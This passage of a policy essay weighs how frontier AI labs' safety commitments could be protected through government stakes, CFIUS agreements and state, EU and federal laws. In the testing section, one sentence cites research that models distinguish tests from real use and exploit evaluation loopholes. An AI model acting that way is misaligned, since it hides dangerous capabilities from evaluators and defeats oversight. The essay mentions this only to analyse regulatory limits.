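Four months after the ultimatum, the same administration asked OpenAI to be more careful. On June 26 the company announced that it would delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Reuters reported that officials wanted early access to powerful models to look for threats such as cyberattacks. Until the full launch, only customers cleared by the government could use the model (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

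Axios reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to help. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House then cleared the release, which OpenAI scheduled for July 9. The delay had lasted 13 days.

OpenAI said a staggered release was not its preferred approach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during talks with the U.S. government but didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safer the model became. The government had not finished the testing standards that a recent executive order called for, so the delay depended on an informal request. A later administration could stop making such requests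 without repealing anything.

Even so, the episode is good evidence that officials don't always want fewer safeguards. The Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models in the same month were also cautious, at least about who could use the models.

The administration's aims may not have changed much between February and July. It wanted to use the best models freely and to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from others. If so, we don't need to assume that a government's aims will change for the argument to hold. Even an administration with consistent aims can stop protecting a safeguard that restricts something it wants to do.

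The government also appears to have acted inconsistently. Lin noted press reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model around April, weeks after the Pentagon designated the company a risk.

Officials are therefore likely to protect some commitments more dependably than others. They have strong reasons to support limits on who can copy a lab's weights or use its models for hacking, but much weaker reasons to support limits on the government's own surveillance or weapons.

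### Proposals for public stakes in the labs

Some 2026 proposals would make the government a part-owner of the labs. OpenAI offered it a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Other leading US labs would contribute similar stakes to a special fund. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* compares this to Alaska's state fund, which invests oil money and shares the returns among the state's residents.

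Altman discussed the idea with President Trump and two cabinet members. Trump said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", but the talks were still at an early stage on July 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Anthropic has said it is not part of the talks. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that Anthropic has supported a related idea, investment accounts for the whole population with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

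Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to create a 50% public holding. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) describes the plan as a part-nationalization of the AI industry that would pay dividends to the public. Neither Sanders's bill nor OpenAI's offer appears to have given the government any shares yet.

The government's power over a lab's safety policy would depend little on the size of its stake. OpenAI's foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders and trust choose Anthropic's, so the government couldn't elect a director at either lab even with half of the ordinary shares. To gain control of either board, it would have to change the lab's charter as well as take shares.

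### What the government can do with its Intel shares

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an example of a passive holding. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in grants that it had awarded Intel but not yet paid out, and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military.

The government can sell its Intel shares and would receive any dividends. It got no board seat and no special right to information. It also agreed to vote with the company's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions.

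That promise keeps the government from running Intel, but it also gives the board a large block of supportive votes. If the government held 5% of a lab on the same terms, and the lab's board proposed a merger with a company that did no safety testing, the government would generally have to vote for it.

One part of the Intel deal does discourage the company from selling its chip-manufacturing business. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. When the market price is higher, the purchase would come at the other shareholders' expense. A lab could use a similar term to discourage the sale of its models, though an owner could decide the sale was worth the cost.

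A president can also put pressure on a company's management without any shareholder rights, so a government's promise to stay passive as a shareholder doesn't limit that pressure. Two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government owned no Intel shares, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, though Tan kept his job.

### Owner, customer and regulator at once

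A government with a stake in a lab could have three conflicting interests in the same decision. Suppose officials are considering whether to ask OpenAI to test a model for three more months before releasing it, and investors expect the delay to reduce the company's value by 2%. As a regulator, the government would weigh that cost against the danger from the model. As the owner of a $42.6 billion stake, it would lose about $850 million. As a customer, it might want the model immediately for military use, with as few restrictions as possible.

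The conflict of interest could also distort competition. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. If the government had already owned part of OpenAI, Anthropic would have had reason to suspect that officials were steering contracts toward the government's own investment. Equal stakes in every lab would remove most of this favoritism, but the government would then profit from the whole industry's growth and might hesitate to impose safety rules that slowed every lab.

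The timing of OpenAI's offer shows how awkward the combination could be. When news of the offer broke on July 2, the White House was still deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6 widely. No public evidence shows that the offer affected the decision. But a company waiting for permission has a reason to be generous, and the prospect of receiving its shares gives officials a reason not to upset it.

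One reply is that the government already profits when companies do. The federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profits, a much larger claim than a 5% stake, and people don't usually conclude that the government can't regulate the companies it taxes. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a small stake. But tax revenue from one company goes into the general budget, while the value of a fund would be visible every day, especially if citizens had accounts in it.

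The size of the stake matters a great deal. If the government divided 5% of OpenAI among about 130 million households, each would get roughly $330 in shares and lose less than $7 if the shares fell 2%. If it divided half the company, each household would get about $3,300 in shares and lose about $66 from the same fall. If households held similar stakes in several labs, voters might begin to object to delays, and politicians would notice.

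### Would public ownership make labs more accountable?

Defenders of public ownership can answer that somebody will own the labs in any case. Voters can remove a government that handles its shares badly, a power they don't have over Anthropic's founders or OpenAI's investors. A public owner could also demand information that private companies now keep secret, and might care about harms to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

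This is a good argument for public influence over the labs, but it applies only if the public's shares come with some power. A passive fund would give citizens dividends without letting them see test results or oppose a release. A holding with ordinary votes would give officials more power, but elections would give the public little control over how they use it, because few people will choose a president based on one shareholder vote about an AI lab's testing budget.

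Three designs deal with the conflict of interest in different ways:

| Design | What it could do for a safety policy | What remains of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Passive fund | Almost nothing | The government still gains from faster growth |
| Listed vetoes held by the government | Block a repeal or a sale | Officials can trade their consent or decline to use the veto |
| Vetoes held by an independent trustee | Block a repeal or a sale, even when officials favor it | The government can still use contracts and regulation to apply pressure |

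An independent trustee is the best answer to the original argument, because the veto would no longer depend on what the executive branch wants. The trustee would need a fixed term, a secure budget and protection from dismissal over a policy disagreement. If the president could appoint and remove the trustee at will, the government would in effect still hold the veto.

A lab could combine the trustee with a passive fund. The fund would hold non-voting shares and pass the dividends to the public, while the trustee would hold the vetoes and have no claim on profits. This would separate the public's financial interest from the power to protect the safety policy. Officials deciding on new regulations would still know, however, that stricter rules might reduce the fund's value.

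A trustee would have made only a limited difference in February 2026. A trustee with a veto over changes to the two limits could have refused the Pentagon's terms if Anthropic's managers had wanted to accept them, but couldn't have prevented the supply-chain designation. A veto in the company's charter also couldn't have overridden a valid order under the Defense Production Act, though no court has decided whether that law could force a lab to supply a model without its restrictions.

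## Could a national security agreement carry safety commitments?

The Pentagon could pressure Anthropic without owning any of it, but CFIUS can set terms for a lab only when a foreign investor is involved. A hypothetical case helps show which safety commitments those terms could include.

Suppose a fund owned by an allied government agrees to buy 12% of the votes in an American frontier lab and take one of its seven board seats. The lab has published a safety framework and promised to secure its model weights, test for dangerous capabilities before release, pause at a stated threshold, refuse certain military uses, and keep independent trustees who elect four of the seven directors.

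The stake wouldn't give the fund control, but the board seat would let CFIUS review the purchase, because the lab holds health information about more than a million users. Investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand can be exempt, but the fund is from another country. The fund files voluntarily so that the government can't easily undo the purchase later. CFIUS finds a security risk and offers to clear the deal with a national security agreement. The lab's founders worry about what later owners will do, so they ask to put all five promises in the agreement.

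### Five sample clauses

The lawyers might draft one sentence for each promise:

- Weight security: "The lab shall keep its unreleased model weights on systems that the fund and its representatives cannot reach, and shall log every copy."
- Testing: "The lab shall give an outside evaluator approved by the government 30 days of full access to each frontier model before releasing it."
- Pause: "If a model completes at least 30 of the 50 simulated cyberattacks in Annex A, the lab shall stop training and releasing it until the government accepts its safeguards."
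- Military uses: "The lab shall not supply models to any customer, including the US government, for weapons that choose human targets without human approval."
- Trustees: "The lab shall keep the trustees' power to elect four of its seven directors, and the fund shall not vote to reduce it."

The last column of the table assumes that the American buyer purchases the whole lab, including the fund's shares.

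| Clause | Does this deal create the risk? | Can a monitor check it? | Who may waive it? | Survives the fund's exit? | Survives a later sale to an American buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Yes | Yes, from logs and network controls | CFIUS | Probably not, except for secrets the fund has already learned | Probably not |
| Testing | Only if the fund is likely to push for less of it | The number of days, but not easily the quality | CFIUS | Probably not | Probably not |
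| Pause | Only if the fund is likely to oppose a pause | Partly, because the score depends on who runs the test | CFIUS | Probably not | Probably not |
| Military uses | No | Rarely, because the work is often classified | CFIUS, whose members include the Pentagon | Probably not | Probably not |
| Trustees | Partly, through the fund's votes | Yes, from the charter and voting records | CFIUS | The clause probably not, but the charter provision yes | The clause probably not, and the buyer may be able to amend the charter |

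CFIUS could waive any of these clauses without asking the trustees or telling the public. The last two columns are mostly negative because CFIUS has to consider ending the agreement once the fund is no longer an investor. If an American company bought only the other 88% of the votes, the agreement would stay in force, because the fund would still have its board seat.

The founders could make a promise last longer by having the agreement require a change to the lab's charter, as U.S. Steel's agreement did. That change would remain after the fund left, but a new owner with enough votes could then amend the charter unless someone else held a veto.

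### Why weight security fits best

The fund's director will receive board papers and may ask for briefings on unreleased models. Before the deal, nobody working for that government had a right to this information. CFIUS can therefore show that the purchase creates a new route to the lab's secrets, even if the fund has no plans to use it. The monitor can compare the access logs with a list of authorized staff, and neither side can argue much about what the results mean.

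Still, the clause protects less than the lab's original promise, which was to guard its weights against everyone, including criminals and its own employees. The clause is aimed at one shareholder. CFIUS could justify requiring the lab to log every copy, because the logs could help catch leaks to the fund. It would have more trouble justifying background checks on every engineer, because the lab needed those before the fund invested.

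Part of the clause could also stay in force after the fund sells its stake. The fund's former director will remember what the board discussed, so the agreement could require the fund to return documents and keep the lab's secrets.

### The trustees

The trustee clause is easy to check. The half that stops the fund from voting to remove the trustees is also easy to justify, because CFIUS often limits a foreign investor's influence over a company and officials would recognize this as an ordinary restriction. If removal takes two thirds of all the votes and holders of 58% want it, they would fail without the fund's 12%, which would bring them to 70%.

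The other half of the clause, which requires the lab to keep the trustees' power, is harder to defend because American shareholders could try to remove the trustees without the fund's help, and that risk existed before the deal. CFIUS might offer the founders only the restriction on the fund's votes, which wouldn't stop holders of 70% from removing the trustees later.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could require OpenAI's foundation to keep its power over the company's board because they were enforcing charity law. CFIUS would need a national security reason to do the same for the trustees.

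### Testing and pausing

A fund with one of seven board seats can't shorten the lab's tests on its own. To include the testing clause, CFIUS would need evidence that the fund was likely to try, such as emails urging faster releases or a record of cutting research at other companies. An allied fund that wants steady returns may have left no such evidence.

A monitor could count the 30 days and confirm that the evaluator had full access, but would find it harder to judge whether the tests were any good. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. The lab could comply with the clause and still release a model that behaved well only during the 30 days.

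The monitor may also have the wrong incentives. In *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, Heifetz and Grotto (2025) point out that a company generally needs CFIUS's approval to hire a new monitor or auditor. This makes it hard to replace one who demands too much, and lets the monitor expand a compliance program that the company pays for. Heifetz, a CFIUS lawyer, and Grotto, who served on the National Security Council, say CFIUS lawyers widely agree that auditors have a reason to create excessive costs. A lab might therefore spend heavily on paperwork without getting better tests of its models, since a specialist in access controls may know little about how to find a model's hidden abilities. Heifetz and Grotto want common professional standards for monitors, which could include technical skills.

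The pause clause sets a numerical threshold, but whether a model reaches it depends on how the tests are run. Suppose the lab's own team runs the 50 simulated attacks and the model completes 28. An outside evaluator gives the same model better tools and more computing power, and it completes 33. The lab says the model is below the threshold of 30, and the evaluator says it is above. The agreement would need to specify who runs the tests and with what tools, and someone would have to update the list of attacks as defenses improved.

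If the lab had to pause training, inspectors could examine its computing records to see whether it had stopped. They would also need a rule for deciding when a "new" model was only the old one under another name. Officials might not want to enforce the pause, for fear that Chinese labs would catch up.

### Why refusal of military uses fits worst

The promise to refuse certain military uses restrains the US government, and the fund's purchase doesn't make the government any more likely to break it. To include the promise in a national security agreement, CFIUS would have to describe the Defense Department's use of the lab's models as a national security risk caused by an allied investor. The department is a member of CFIUS and could oppose the clause during negotiations or ask for a waiver later.

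A monitor would also struggle to check compliance with the clause. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its models, and an outside monitor would need access to classified operations to see more.

The review could leave the lab with less freedom to refuse military work. CFIUS agreements sometimes require a company to keep supplying the government for a set period. If the fund's home country opposes autonomous weapons and the fund's director is likely to vote against selling models for them, CFIUS might see that vote as the risk and ask the lab to guarantee supply or exclude the director from decisions about military contracts. A supply guarantee would conflict with the limits the founders entered the talks to protect. A lab that values these limits would do better to keep them in its own contracts and out of the CFIUS negotiations.

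### How the answer changes with the buyer

Suppose the fund buys the same 12% in non-voting shares, with no board seat and no access to technical information. It would have neither control nor any of the rights that make a minority investment reviewable, so CFIUS couldn't demand an agreement, and none of the five clauses would exist. According to Heifetz and Grotto, investors already commonly keep minority stakes below 10% because of CFIUS's rules.

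A fund might also try to buy passive shares immediately and take a board seat after CFIUS approves. Since May 2023, CFIUS has treated such a deal as complete when the investor gets its first shares. If the lab produces critical technology and filing is mandatory, the fund has to file 30 days before it buys anything. Heifetz and Grotto want CFIUS to drop this interpretation because it slows down investments they consider harmless. But it also lets officials negotiate before the lab has received the money, when the lab and the fund have the most reason to accept the government's terms.

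If the fund belonged to an adversary state, CFIUS would probably block the deal. The government rejected TikTok's draft agreement partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance by an owner it distrusted, and the Trump administration has promised to stop using open-ended agreements with investors from adversary countries. Blocking the deal would keep the fund away from the weights, but without an agreement, the lab's board could drop all five promises at any time.

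A wholly American buyer could purchase the entire lab without CFIUS review. There would again be no national security agreement to contain the founders' five clauses, even though this buyer would have far more power over the lab than the allied fund with its single director. To restrain an American owner, the founders would have to rely on the lab's charter, its contracts and safety laws.

### Safety laws that apply to any owner

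The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, whether its owners are foreign or American. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

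The framework must describe how the lab secures unreleased weights, sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. The lab must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

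A takeover can add to a lab's duties. The strictest rules apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and affiliates include any company that controls the developer. If a company with $10 billion in revenue bought a lab with $100 million, the lab would become a large developer, subject to those rules. The allied fund's 12% stake would probably not have this effect, because the fund wouldn't control the lab.

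SB 53 lets each lab choose how strict its framework is. The law would hold our lab to its promises on weight security and testing for as long as they stayed in the framework. It would also hold the lab to the pause, but a new owner could delete the threshold and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The law wouldn't protect the limits on military uses, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It requires a lab to describe its internal governance, but not to give trustees any power.

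California's penalties are small for a company of this size. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. If a lab expected to earn $2 billion by releasing a model a month early, a single $1 million fine would equal 0.05% of that amount.

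California may at least hear about a violation from the lab's staff. The law bars developers from punishing covered employees who report one, and those who successfully sue over retaliation can recover their legal fees. Legislators removed contractors from this protection. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's basic approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while the government verifies their claims. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

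New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and resembles California's SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act would cover the same commitments as SB 53 and has the same weakness, which is that the lab writes its own standard. Illinois has also passed a frontier model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

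The EU AI Act sets duties that a lab can't remove by editing its own policy. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it (including through adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

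The Act would therefore bind a lab to its promises on weights and testing better than the state laws do, although the lab could dispute what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity. It sets no threshold at which a lab must stop training. It also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and doesn't require trustees. A lab could avoid most of the Act's duties for a particular model by keeping it off the European market.

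### The federal bills

No federal law yet imposes similar duties, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the government could also require limits on how fast a company's models improved, which might slow training as well as release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*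 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would also include civil penalties and calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to examine the models.

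| Law or bill | Weight security | Testing before release | Pause at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Lab must follow its own published practices | Lab must follow its own published practices | Only while the lab's framework includes it |
| EU AI Act | Lab must provide adequate protection | Lab must evaluate the model | No fixed threshold, but regulators can withdraw a model |
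| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Depends on the federal standards | Government evaluators test the model | Government can block release and limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Depends on the conditions for approval | Independent organizations examine the model | No release without approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal standard | Independent organizations examine the model | Government can block a dangerous model |

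None of these laws or bills appears to protect a lab's trustees or its refusal of military uses. The federal bills also let the executive branch decide whether to block a model, so officials could be as reluctant to use that power as to enforce a clause in a CFIUS agreement. But the duties would continue after a foreign investor left, and officials couldn't cancel them without Congress.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers part of the pause promise. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. However,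 the bill wouldn't require a lab to pause when a model reached the lab's own threshold.

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to start testing advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

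Any of these bills may fail or change. The draft SAFE AI Act delays most of its measures by 18 months, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. Emergency orders to halt a model, however, would be available almost immediately. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, but a later administration could drop that demand without asking Congress.

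A new federal law could also weaken existing protection. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a September Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. The three newer proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

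Larger penalties could partly make up for the loss of state laws. A federal draft from June 2026 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with the $1 million to $3 million that IAPP gives as the cap under state laws.

### The objection to using CFIUS for safety

Critics can argue that safety clauses would stretch a security law beyond its purpose and discourage foreign investment. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that CFIUS has authority over more than 10,000 deals a year. It has recently reviewed 300 to 500 of them annually and intervened in a few dozen. At least 95% of the deals under its authority are therefore never reviewed, but the parties still have to consider whether they might be. Heifetz and Grotto think the legal work this requires early in a deal is probably the largest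 cost of the system.

Safety clauses would make returns harder to predict, because a fund buying into a lab would have to guess whether officials might demand a month of testing or a pause. Small companies would suffer most. A legal bill of $500,000 would use up 5% of a $10 million funding round, but less than 0.002% of a $30 billion round like Anthropic's. Some investors would respond by giving up board seats and votes, as in the case of the non-voting stake, and CFIUS would then have fewer deals in which to ask for safety terms.

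Heifetz and Grotto also report a consensus among CFIUS lawyers that officials increasingly use mitigation to protect themselves from political criticism. After a serious AI accident, officials might add safety terms to every AI deal, whether or not the investor had made the lab more dangerous. Heifetz and Grotto would require senior officials to certify that each measure was necessary and suited to the risk, and would have agreements expire after five years unless officials renewed that finding. In the invented case, even the weight security clause could lapse while the fund still had its board seat.

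Their paper is better evidence of how CFIUS looks to the lawyers who deal with it than of how much investment it prevents. It draws on dozens of lawyers with long experience, but doesn't estimate the lost investment in dollars.

Supporters of safety clauses can reply that mitigation already places extensive limits on how companies behave. U.S. Steel needs consent to close mills, cut salaries or sell steel too cheaply, and Heifetz and Grotto themselves mention vetoes over significant corporate decisions as a form of mitigation. CFIUS also treated possible cuts to Qualcomm's research as a security concern. A test for whether a model can attack power stations is more obviously related to national security than a minimum price for steel.

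This reply is persuasive about what officials are willing to ask for, but less persuasive about what the law allows. Nippon Steel accepted its terms because it wanted the deal, and no court has ruled on whether CFIUS could have imposed them. The founders in the invented case wouldn't challenge clauses they had requested. A later owner might challenge the testing clause by arguing that it never addressed a risk from the fund's purchase, or might ask CFIUS to remove it.

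A federal safety law would make the testing clause even harder to justify, because CFIUS can act only where other laws don't adequately address the risk. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and government evaluators tested every frontier model, CFIUS would have little reason to require its own tests, though it would still have a reason to deny the fund's director access to the weights.
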